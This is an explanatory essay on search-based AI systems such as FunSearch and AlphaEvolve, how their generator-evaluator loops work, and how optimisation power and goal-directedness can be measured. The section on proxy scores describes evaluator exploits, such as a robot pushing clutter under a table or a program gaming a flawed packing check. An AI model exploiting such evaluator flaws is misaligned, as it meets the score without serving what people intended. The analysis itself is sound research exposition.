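# Optimisation power and goal-directedness in search-based AI systems

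## How search-based AI systems work

A search-based AI system generates many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one automatically, and uses the scores to decide what to try next or what to keep. The idea is decades old. Evolutionary algorithms, which programmers have long used to evolve software, keep a population of designs and repeatedly copy the better ones with small changes. Older methods changed programs at random, within rules that an expert had to write by hand. Newer systems have a large language model, a neural network trained on text and code, write each new version of the program. Google DeepMind built the two best-known examples, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. The field has grown quickly, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a catalogue of more than 180 papers on discovering algorithms with language models.

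A search-based AI system can produce work that looks purposeful. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, no three of them in a line, which was larger than any such set mathematicians knew. The system consists of a language model that completes fragments of code, a short script that checks and counts points, and a database of earlier programs. It is natural to describe the system as trying to find large sets, though it is unclear whether anything in it has a purpose.

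Researchers disagree about whether AlphaEvolve is an agent. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call it a coding agent in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced it. Davis (2025) objects in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that it is "in no sense an agent", any more than a desk calculator is, because an agent is something that acts. Whether a system is an agent in this sense does not settle much about whether it has a purpose, since Davis counts a thermostat as an agent because it turns the furnace on and off. Answering that second question requires looking at what each part of the system does.

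### The parts of the loop

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) test AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describe it as a generator joined to an evaluator. The generator, here a language model, proposes candidates, which are possible solutions and usually take the form of programs or objects that programs produce. The evaluator is the code that runs each candidate and scores it. A selection rule then decides which candidates stay in the store and which go into the generator's next prompt. This process repeats over many rounds as the search loop, and one independent launch of the loop is a run.

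Suppose the task is to place five non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Someone writes an evaluator that runs a program, checks that its circles stay inside the square and do not overlap, and returns the sum of their radii. The starting program places five circles of radius 0.1 in a row across the square and scores 0.50.

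In the first round the prompt contains that program, and the model writes two new ones. One cuts the square into nine equal cells and puts a circle in five of them, for a score of 0.83. The other puts a circle of radius 0.25 in each corner and a fifth of radius 0.15 in the middle. The radii add up to 1.15, but the middle circle overlaps the other four, so the evaluator marks the program invalid and the selection rule drops it.

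The second prompt contains the programs that scored 0.50 and 0.83. The model returns two new programs. One is the 0.83 program with its variables renamed, and it scores 0.83 again. The other puts four equal circles in the corners and a fifth in the centre, then enlarges all five until they touch. Each has a radius of 0.207, and the score is 1.04. In the third round, one of the new programs allows circles of different sizes. The radius of the corner circles grows to 0.25, that of the middle one shrinks to 0.10, and the score reaches 1.10.

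Nobody planned that sequence. In the first round, the loop discarded something very close to its final answer because this evaluator gives no credit for a near miss. It got back there two rounds later through a different program. From outside, though, the record of best scores (0.50, 0.83, 1.04, 1.10) looks like steady progress towards a goal. With more circles, the gains become much smaller. Novikov and colleagues report raising the best known sum of radii in one packing problem from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

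### Best-of-n, tree search and evolutionary search

The same generator and evaluator can be used in quite different procedures. In best-of-n, the generator produces n independent candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The generator never receives the scores, so later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones, but all of them can run at the same time. If one attempt in a thousand is good enough, three thousand attempts will probably include at least one that is.

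Tree search uses scores during the search to decide where to look next. The starting point is the root of a tree, and each complete or partial candidate is a node from which the tree can branch. At each step, the system picks a node, uses the generator to produce one or more continuations, and scores them. Depending on the scores, it either goes deeper along that branch or returns to an earlier one and tries something else.

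Evolutionary search stores candidates in a population, rather than in a tree as tree search does. Any stored candidate can become a parent, and one prompt can include several parents, so a trick from one lineage can end up in another. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) reports that most systems that discover algorithms with language models use an evolutionary outer loop. It links this choice to the highly irregular structure of program space, where a small edit to a program may change its score enormously or not at all.

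Some search procedures reuse earlier results without favouring high scores. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes one in which each prompt contains randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without error. The procedure is a useful comparison for measuring how much selection by score contributes.

Best-of-n also applies to whole runs, because researchers usually run an evolutionary search several times and keep the best result. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, call the number of runs the width of a search and the number of rounds in each run its depth, so *k* runs of *t* rounds use *k* × *t* proposals. On a circle-packing task with 200 rounds per run, OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, had an expected best score of 2.547 from one run and 2.623 from forty. For EvoX, a system that evolves its own selection rule along with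 the programs, the expected best score rose from 2.614 to 2.636 over the same range. A published record can therefore owe much to repetition, and measuring how much optimisation a search applied requires counting the runs as well as the rounds.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presents FunSearch, a system for problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. The user supplies the evaluator and usually a skeleton, a program whose routine parts stay fixed while the search rewrites one function. The paper's main example is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three possible values per coordinate, such that no three points lie in a line. The skeleton is a greedy procedure that starts from an empty set and keeps adding the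 highest-priority point that does not break this rule. The search changes only the priority function, which assigns a number to every point and initially gives them all the same one.

Each prompt contains two earlier versions of this function, followed by the header of an empty priority_v2. The lower-scoring version is named priority_v0 and the higher-scoring one priority_v1. Codey, a language model for code whose weights stay fixed, fills in the body of priority_v2. The evaluator then runs the completed program. If the program crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid set, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system adds it to the database with its score.

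The prompt indicates quality only through the order of the version numbers. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model makes little use of the problem's context, and they suggest thinking of it as a source of varied programs with occasional interesting ideas.

A source like that has to be sampled many times. The experiments drew on the order of a million samples from the model, and even so only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. *The Little Scientist* (2026) puts a single related construction at 2,000,000 programs and 800 to 1,400 US dollars of cloud computing.

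### How the store preserves variety

A loop that always built on its single best program would soon store only near-copies of it. In the packing example, if every stored layout used equal-sized circles, the best score could stay at 1.04 for a long time, because five equal circles cannot score higher and a model prompted only with such layouts may keep producing them. Much of the engineering in these systems goes into preventing this loss of variety.

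FunSearch divides its population into islands, groups of programs that start from the same initial program and evolve separately. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), a reimplementation of FunSearch by Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues, uses the same scheme. An island that gets stuck therefore wastes a few hours of computing but does not affect the rest of the run.

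Within an island, FunSearch groups together the programs that have identical scores on every test input, and it picks group *i* as the source of the next parent with probability

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

Here *s* is a group's score and *T*, the temperature, sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. With two groups at 0.83 and 1.04, the rule picks the better one 55% of the time when *T* is 1 and 89% of the time when *T* is 0.1. FunSearch lowers the temperature as an island fills up, then resets it to its starting value and repeats. Within the chosen group, it favours shorter programs.

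*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced a different kind of store, the MAP-Elites archive. The user chooses a score and, separately, a few features in which candidates may differ, then divides the range of each feature into steps to form a grid of cells that each hold at most one candidate. For robots, the score might be speed and the features height, weight and energy use. One cell would then hold the fastest tall, heavy, efficient robot found so far, and another the fastest short, light, efficient one. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the candidate in it, and measures the new candidate's score and features. It puts the new candidate in the cell that matches those features if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

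A candidate in such an archive competes only with candidates that have similar features. If one feature of the packing programs were the number of different circle sizes, the first clumsy layout with two sizes would keep its place however good the equal-sized layouts became, and the third-round improvement could develop from it. The score determines only which candidate occupies each cell, not which one is chosen as a parent.

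AlphaEvolve's database is inspired by both islands and MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve's successors mostly work on this same part of the loop. *LabBook* (2026) names ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX as systems that refine how to choose parents, encourage novelty, allocate computing resources or adapt the search strategy during the search.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses FunSearch's loop at a larger scale. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines, changing only the blocks of code the user has marked. In each round, the system takes a parent program and a few others for inspiration from the database, builds a prompt from them, and asks the model for a list of edits. Each edit gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The system applies the edits, runs the resulting program through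 the evaluator, and stores the program and its scores in the database.

The version that Novikov and colleagues describe used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. Mixing models may improve results as well as reduce cost. Georgiev and colleagues observed that runs with only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, possibly because the weaker model's different ideas added variety.

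The prompt changed too. FunSearch's model continued a numbered series of functions, while the sample prompt in the AlphaEvolve white paper contains instructions to act as an expert software developer and keep improving the code, with each earlier program printed beneath its scores. This change bears on the question of purpose because the model now receives the measure and its current value, along with an instruction to improve it.

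According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions. Davis, who is sceptical about much else in the paper, finds this drop remarkable and wants to know how it was achieved. Stronger models and fuller prompts are probably part of the explanation, since performance fell when Novikov and colleagues removed either. But the amount of search per sample can also differ. FunSearch needed evaluations that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Comparing only the number of samples leaves out any search done during those hours, and AlphaEvolve's most productive mathematical set-up does a great deal of it then.

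### Candidates that are themselves searches

Georgiev and colleagues call this set-up search mode. They explain that calling a language model is vastly slower than checking one arrangement of circles, so a loop that makes one call per arrangement gives up the computer's main advantage, its speed. In search mode, the candidate is therefore a search program. The evaluator gives the program the best construction found so far and a fixed time budget (1,000 seconds in the white paper's example), then scores it by the best construction it produces in that time. A single call to the model can then start a search through millions of constructions.

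For the packing problem, a candidate in search mode would be a program that takes the current best layout, spends 1,000 seconds adjusting the circles and keeps any change that raises the total. Its score depends on when the evaluator runs it, because the layout it has to improve on keeps getting better. A program that made the largest gain in the first hour might well score nothing in the tenth. Novikov and colleagues report that the final constructions often came from a succession of specialised programs, in which early ones made large gains from simple or random starts and later ones fine-tuned layouts already close to the best.

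There are now two searches, one inside the other, and they may optimise different quantities. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, the outer evaluator scored each program by how few multiplications its best method needed and how often the program reached that number from different random starts. The programs themselves were numerical optimisers that minimised a loss, a formula for how far the current attempt is from a correct method, and the language model rewrote this formula. The version shown in the white paper took 15 mutations to reach, and its loss includes new penalties for large values and for values far from whole or half numbers. The loss is an objective written in readable code inside one part of the system, and it differs from the score that decided whether that part survived.

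In search mode, a program tuned to improve one layout of one size may be useless for any other. Georgiev and colleagues also used a "generalizer mode", in which the program must produce a construction for any problem size and the evaluator tests it across a range of sizes.

### What "without an explicit objective" can mean

The phrase "optimisation without an explicit objective" comes up easily with systems like these, and it can mean three different things.

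A search-based system can have a written score that no part of the system represents as a goal. FunSearch comes close to this: its evaluator only computes a number, its selection rule compares numbers without any information about what they measure, and its model adds the next function to a series. The sets it finds still get larger. AlphaEvolve fits the description less well because its model's prompt includes the score and an instruction to improve. Whether the model then represents a higher score as a goal depends on what happens inside it. Some newer designs fit even less well. EvoTune, which *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* discusses, keeps training its language model on the solutions the search produces, so the scores affect the model's weights as well as its prompts. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a persistent language-model agent runs each island and does its own experiments between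 formal evaluations.

The phrase can also mean that the score is an explicit objective but doesn't quite match the intention it stands in for, which nobody wrote down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose owner wants everything in the house put where it belongs, but whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot can earn that reward by pushing things under the table. The packing evaluator would have had the same weakness if it had checked for overlaps but not for circles extending outside the square. A program could then have beaten every real packing by returning five enormous circles far apart. The intended objective is what people want, and a proxy score is a score that can diverge from it. An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores highly through a flaw in the evaluator without meeting the intended objective.

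How much the score can differ from the intended goal depends on the problem. For cap sets they can hardly differ, because the score is the number of points, which is exactly what mathematicians want to know. When Google used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in its data centres, the score came from a simulator running on records of past workloads, a carefully tested stand-in for the real system. Novikov and colleagues also mention properties that are hard to put into an evaluation function, such as a program's simplicity. AlphaEvolve lets the user have a language model grade these properties, but the grade is also a proxy.

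Some search systems have no target score. Novelty search, for example, selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Most program-search systems do have a score, usually written in readable code, but the code doesn't settle whether any part of the system represents the score as a goal, or how well the score matches what people wanted. The two can vary independently. In FunSearch's work on cap sets, for example, the score matches the mathematicians' aim almost perfectly, but the system's model barely represents that score.

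## What optimisation is and how its strength is measured

The best score in the packing example rose from 0.50 to 1.10 in three rounds. It seems natural to call that optimisation, but it is harder to say how much took place. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures how unlikely the result would have been without optimisation. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) asks whether the process would still reach its target if someone interfered with it. A search can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

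### How unlikely the result was

Yudkowsky's measure needs an ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a baseline, which gives each outcome a probability in the absence of optimisation. Optimisation power is then the improbability, under the baseline, of doing at least as well as the process did:

$$\text{optimisation power}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

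If all outcomes are equally likely, this probability is the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, which corresponds to 2 bits. Every further bit halves the share, so a share of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since the shares can be extremely small. Yudkowsky's example is the chance that randomly reordering the letters in a book would produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

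FunSearch found its 512-point set in 4 of 140 runs. That is a one-in-35 result, or 5.1 bits of optimisation, if the baseline is a single run of FunSearch. The figure is far higher against a random collection of points from the grid.

The measure depends only on the result, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it ignores the number of trials. A process that needs a billion attempts scores the same as one that reaches the same result in ten. Another commenter replied by distinguishing power, which is visible in the result, from effort, which depends on how a particular search works. Both matter for search-based systems, and the relation between them is simplest in best-of-n.

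### Ten bits from 1,024 samples

Suppose a system generates 1,024 independent candidates and keeps the best. A candidate's rank is the share of the generator's output that it matches or beats, so a single sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* samples ranks below a value τ only if all *n* samples do, which has probability τⁿ. On average, a share of 1/(*n* + 1) of the generator's output is therefore better than the winner. For 1,024 samples, that share is about 1/1,024, or 10 bits of optimisation.

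Doubling the number of samples adds only one bit of optimisation. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million independent samples, and reaching 30 takes about a billion.

Researchers who use best-of-n to improve the answers of language models usually report another quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the distribution of winners with the generator's own distribution. The winner's rank has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single sample, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

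$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 1,024 this is about 5.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, or 8.6 bits.

The divergence is 1.4 bits short of 10 because best-of-n does not apply a sharp cut-off. A system that always returned a random candidate from the top 1/1,024 of the generator's output would make each of those candidates 1,024 times as likely as before, so its divergence would be exactly 10 bits. With best-of-n, about 37% of attempts have no sample in the top 1/1,024, so the winner comes from lower down. A candidate exactly at the cut-off is only about 377 times as likely to be the winner as to be a single sample. The winners are therefore more spread out than the top 1/1,024, and their distribution is closer to the generator's own.

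Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the system returns the better output rises from 1/2 towards 1. That probability can at most double, so the true divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.6 bits at 1,024 samples and keeps growing as more are drawn.

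The formula can overstate the divergence when the generator repeats outputs, because further samples add nothing once it has produced its best one. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. With 1,024 samples and no output more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats. But if the generator writes the same short program once in every hundred attempts, the bound is too large to be useful.

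Their proof also assumes that no two outputs have the same score, but ties are common in program search. Suppose a quarter of the programs a model writes get the highest possible score. However many samples the system draws, the result measures at most 2 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, and if the system breaks ties at random, the divergence cannot exceed 2 bits either.

### What the model supplies and what selection supplies

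All of these figures use the generator as the baseline, so they leave out the generator's own contribution. Suppose a random program has a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of being good at some task, and a program written by a language model has a 2⁻¹⁰ chance. About a thousand samples from the model will probably include a good program. Relative to random programs, finding it takes 60 bits of optimisation. The model supplies 50 bits by making good programs 2⁵⁰ times more likely, and selection supplies the other 10.

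Without the model, the same search would need about 2⁶⁰ samples. At a million programs a second, that would take more than 36,000 years.

If a better model raised the probability of a good program to 2⁻⁵, selection would have to supply only 5 bits, though the final program might be identical. This is one way to think about the drop from the millions of samples FunSearch used to the thousands AlphaEvolve needs. A thousandfold reduction removes about 10 of the bits that selection among independent samples could provide, and something else has to supply them.

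Part of that can come from feedback. In an evolutionary search the samples are not independent, because earlier successes change what the model is likely to write. Suppose each new prompt made the model write as though it were sampling only from the best hundredth of its previous output. Ten rounds of 100 samples would then amount to about 66 bits of optimisation relative to the first prompt, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 independent samples. Real loops fall well short of this, since a model that has seen a good program often writes a worse one. Even so, counting samples alone can badly understate a loop's optimisation power.

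People choose baselines too, often without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because their own abilities are already part of the baseline. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue would likewise count its optimisation only once, when they wrote the program, but against a baseline of random legal moves, it does new optimisation in every game. AlphaEvolve's search mode raises the same issue, because a single program from the language model may test millions of constructions.

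### Why no search method is best on every problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, averaged over all possible problems, no search procedure can supply the 50 bits without knowing something about the problem.

They treat a search algorithm as a rule that looks at the points tried so far, along with their scores, and chooses a new point. The numbers of points and of possible scores are finite, as they are on any digital computer. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

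$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where *f* runs over every possible scoring function and *d*ₘ is the list of scores that the algorithm has seen after trying *m* different points. Summed over all functions, every list of scores is equally likely under both algorithms, and so any measure of success that depends only on those scores has the same average.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three programs and each scores either 0 or 1, which allows eight scoring functions. An algorithm that tries any two of the programs will find at least one that scores 1 under six of the eight functions. Using the first score to choose the second program doesn't help, because whatever the first program scored, each untried program scores 1 under half of the functions consistent with that score.

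The same holds for large problems. Averaged over all possible functions, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding a high point than one that always moves downhill. On average, *m* evaluations give about log₂ *m* bits of optimisation, as in best-of-n, and no algorithm does better.

Anything beyond that must come from a match between the algorithm and the problem. Wolpert and Macready describe this match geometrically, as how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it has to solve. Circle packing has a lot of structure to exploit. Moving one circle slightly usually changes the score slightly, so a program can improve the score step by step through small adjustments. A language model also receives a description of the problem and has learned from its training which kinds of code tend to work. If someone shuffled the packing scores at random among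 all possible programs, this knowledge would be useless. Selection would still find the top 1/1,024 of whatever the model wrote, but the model would no longer contribute its 50 bits.

The theorem's practical importance is debatable, because nobody needs to solve every possible problem. Most of the functions it averages over are patternless lists of numbers that no one would write as an evaluator. The theorem also counts only evaluations of different points, so it does not cover differences in running time. Still, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the theorem, that many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how they got around it. For a search-based system, that explanation would have to include the language model and the structure of the task, as well as the selection rule.

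In a less familiar companion to the theorem, Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's past results in a single run on a function give no grounds for predicting its future results on that function, unless one assumes something about how the two are related. A steady rise from 0.50 to 1.10 is a reason to expect more progress only because packing problems tend to behave that way.

### Whether the process recovers from disturbance

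Yudkowsky's measure can give a high value to things that don't seem to optimise. Daniel Filan's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules inside a bottle. That arrangement is extremely unlikely if the baseline lets the molecules go anywhere. Flint rules out the bottle cap by looking at the process instead of the result.

Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. So does a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. A bottle of water does not qualify, because nothing brings back a molecule that escapes. Neither do billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one changes where all of them come to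 rest.

Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess partway through, later steps correct it, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint gives the basin of attraction as every number the computer can represent, which is too broad. The program recovers within a range of positive guesses, but changing the guess to −1 makes it settle on −1.414, and changing it to 0 makes it stop there.

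The equivalent test for a search loop is to delete half of its stored candidates. Suppose half are deleted at random after the third round of the packing example. The best layout, which scores 1.10, has an even chance of surviving. If it is lost but the 1.04 layout remains, the next prompts will contain equal-sized circles again, and the model may well try varying their sizes as it did before. If only the original row of five circles remains, the loop needs more rounds but can still reach higher scores. The generator and evaluator are intact, so they still move the search towards higher scores from whatever candidates remain.

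FunSearch's regular clearing of its weaker islands is a milder disturbance of the same kind, because the best program always survives it.

Whether a loop passes the test depends on how narrowly we define the target. FunSearch would probably recover from losing half its programs if the target is a large cap set. But few runs reach a 512-point set at all, so if that is the target, a run that lost the crucial program would probably never find it again. AlphaEvolve's search mode could be fragile for a different reason: if the deletion removed both the best construction and the programs that work from a random start, the remaining fine-tuning programs might make little progress.

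Best-of-n looks much weaker by this test than by Yudkowsky's. If someone deletes 512 of its 1,024 candidates before it selects the best, the result falls from 10 bits to 9 on average, and the system does not correct for the loss. It could draw 512 more samples, but it would not use the earlier ones to improve them.

Loops are much less robust to changes in the evaluator. If someone reverses the sign of the score, the same loop will search for the worst packings as persistently as it did for the best. Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a tiny change can leave the system optimising towards a different target. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, because changing where it settles requires reshaping the valley.

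### Searching without a target score

Both definitions seem to require a target, either the top of an ordering or a small set of states. Novelty search has no target of the usual kind, because it rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search, tested it on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm produced new networks by altering and combining old ones. One version of the algorithm favoured robots that ended closest to the exit. A second version, with otherwise identical settings, favoured robots that ended far from where others had, measured by the average distance to their nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. A third version chose parents at random, to check whether selection had any effect.

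Each version ran 40 times in each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before reaching it.

| Version | Medium maze: successful runs | Hard maze: successful runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rewarded for novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Rewarded for ending near the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

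In the medium maze, novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when the search rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. Closeness to the exit was an informative score in the medium maze but a misleading one in the hard maze, which is an example of the mismatch that Wolpert and Macready describe.

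Yudkowsky's measure can give novelty search credit for reaching the exit. Random selection succeeded in a tenth of the hard-maze runs, so if that is the baseline, success counts as 3.3 bits of optimisation. Novelty search succeeded in almost every run, but it selected robots without regard to the exit. The experimenters supplied the ordering that ranks the exit highest, and they checked whether each robot had reached it only to know when to stop.

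Novelty search is better described as optimising coverage, meaning how much of the maze its robots have reached. Coverage gives a fixed ordering of whole runs, even though a robot's novelty changes as the archive grows. It also suggests how to apply Flint's test, with an archive spread across the maze as the target. If someone deleted half of the archive, the places recorded in that half would count as new again, and the search would move back towards them.

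Lehman and Stanley ran an experiment close to this test. They limited the archive to 250 entries, and once it was full, each new entry overwrote the oldest. Novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, with no significant change in speed. But when they removed two of the outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Robots could now wander into the empty space outside the maze, where there was always somewhere new to go. The walls had kept the number of possible behaviours small enough for novelty search to reach the exit by covering them.

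A process can optimise without scoring the outcome people care about. Novelty search, for example, steadily increases the variety of behaviours it has found. In a maze, it reaches the exit when doing so happens to be one of the behaviours that this variety is bound to include.

### The observer's choices

In the maze, the answer depended on the ordering, which the experimenters chose. This is a general problem with Yudkowsky's measure. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then makes up an ordering that ranks the resulting sequence above all others, the measure gives the coin 30 bits of optimisation power.

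Yudkowsky replies that an ordering that singles out one sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits to describe, which cancels the apparent gain. Treating something as an optimiser is useful only if stating its goal and its power shortens the total description of its behaviour. Search loops do well by this standard. The packing evaluator, for example, existed before the search began, is only a few lines long, and helps predict the outcomes of many runs.

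A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for a measure that would include this, replacing the ordering with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. They compared Yudkowsky's measure with two alternatives. To see how the measures differ, suppose three packing layouts score 0.50, 0.83 and 1.10 and are equally likely under the baseline. Yudkowsky's measure gives the best layout 1.58 bits, and would give it the same number if it scored 0.84 or 100.

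One alternative measures how far outcomes exceed the worst one, then takes the share of the expected excess that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the best layout that share is 0.60/0.93, which gives 0.63 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject this version because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. They write that adding a terrible but impossible outcome can make the measure arbitrarily low. This does not seem to follow from their formula. Adding an impossible layout with a score of −1,000 raises the figure for the best layout to 1.58 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure gives. Their objection still holds, because an impossible outcome should not affect the result at all.

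The other alternative, based on work by John Wentworth, turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. An action then gains one bit for every unit of expected utility. The result therefore depends on the choice of units. Raising expected utility from 0.83 to 1.10 adds 0.27 bits, but it would add 27 bits if the evaluator's totals were in hundredths.

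MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later listed several properties that a utility-based measure ought to have, such as ignoring the choice of units and rising whenever expected utility rises. They showed that any measure with all of these properties is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. To avoid this result, Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up one of the properties and measuring the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would do at least as well. For now, Yudkowsky's cruder measure is probably easier to use for program search, because it needs only an evaluator's ranking of the candidates.

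Flint's definition needs no baseline, but someone has to specify the target states and what it means for them to be few. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that the meaning of "few" is unclear when there are infinitely many states. For example, there are as many positive numbers very close to the square root of 2, in the mathematical sense, as there are positive numbers. Real computers have finitely many states, so they avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose the target.

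The baseline has attracted the sharpest criticism. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's article objected that if the baseline reflects what an observer expects, then learning how a system works makes its results less surprising and so, apparently, less optimised, and an observer who knew everything would find no optimisation anywhere. Another commenter replied that the baseline should describe what to expect if no optimiser were present, so knowing about the optimiser doesn't change it. This answers the objection, but we still have to work out what would have happened without the optimiser. A third commenter argued that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that most of the difficulty is in specifying the right default for each place.

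Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, suggests taking the baseline from the system's own behaviour. One would start the system in many conditions, measure how far it moves up the ordering on average, and compare a particular run with that average. For a search loop, this means launching it from many starting programs. Someone still has to choose those programs, but others can see the choice and repeat the measurement.

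In program search, researchers can also sample the generator directly by giving the model its first prompt thousands of times without feedback and counting how many of its programs match the final result. This works when the answer is around 10 bits. At 60 bits, it would take about 2⁶⁰ samples to find one match, so any figure that large depends on an assumed probability for programs that nobody has seen the model produce without feedback.

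## What makes a system goal-directed

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's pursuit of some outcome explains or predicts its behaviour. Measuring optimisation power in bits shows how far a search got, but not whether anything in the search was pursuing the result. Researchers disagree about how to judge goal-directedness. Some consider only the system's behaviour, while others look for a certain structure inside it or ask how it would respond if its actions had different effects.

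These accounts disagree most clearly when applied to the parts of a search loop. The generator writes programs, the selection rule keeps some of them, and the loop as a whole produces better and better ones. The evolved programs might have goals too, and they vary a great deal. A priority function for cap sets only assigns numbers to points, whereas a packing program in AlphaEvolve's search mode tries huge numbers of layouts.

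### Goals as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing chess against a strong program, for instance, will predict its moves better by assuming it is trying to win than by working through its code.

This approach works well for the whole packing loop. A long run involves thousands of prompts and programs, more than anyone could follow, but someone who assumes that the loop pursues a larger sum of radii can predict fairly well what it will return. They can also predict that the sum will start rising again after the loop loses half its programs. The approach is a poor fit for the selection rule, because everything the rule does can already be predicted from its one line of code.

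The generator falls somewhere between them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggested thinking of FunSearch's model as a source of varied programs, which probably predicts its output better than assuming it wants large cap sets. AlphaEvolve's model receives earlier scores and an instruction to improve the code, so it may be more useful to treat that model as trying to improve the code.

These verdicts depend on who is predicting and what else they know. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. If researchers cut that path, it soon finds the second-best one. A control theorist can describe this with feedback equations, in which each stretch of the mould moves towards a target density. A developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, while a cognitive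 scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, because it has no memory system and no representation of a goal. A computer scientist sees an optimisation algorithm but no true agent. Hallgren argues that each field has chosen a compressed description that suits its own predictions, and that none of them is simply wrong.

Purely behavioural accounts can mistake coincidence for goal-directedness. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock behaves just as it would if it were trying to stop the water. To tell it from an agent, we could look at what happens inside it, or change the pipe's size and see whether the rock adjusts to keep the water blocked.

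### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The bottle cap is not an optimiser in this sense either. It has a purpose because its designer searched for a suitable design, but the cap itself does no searching and has no goal.

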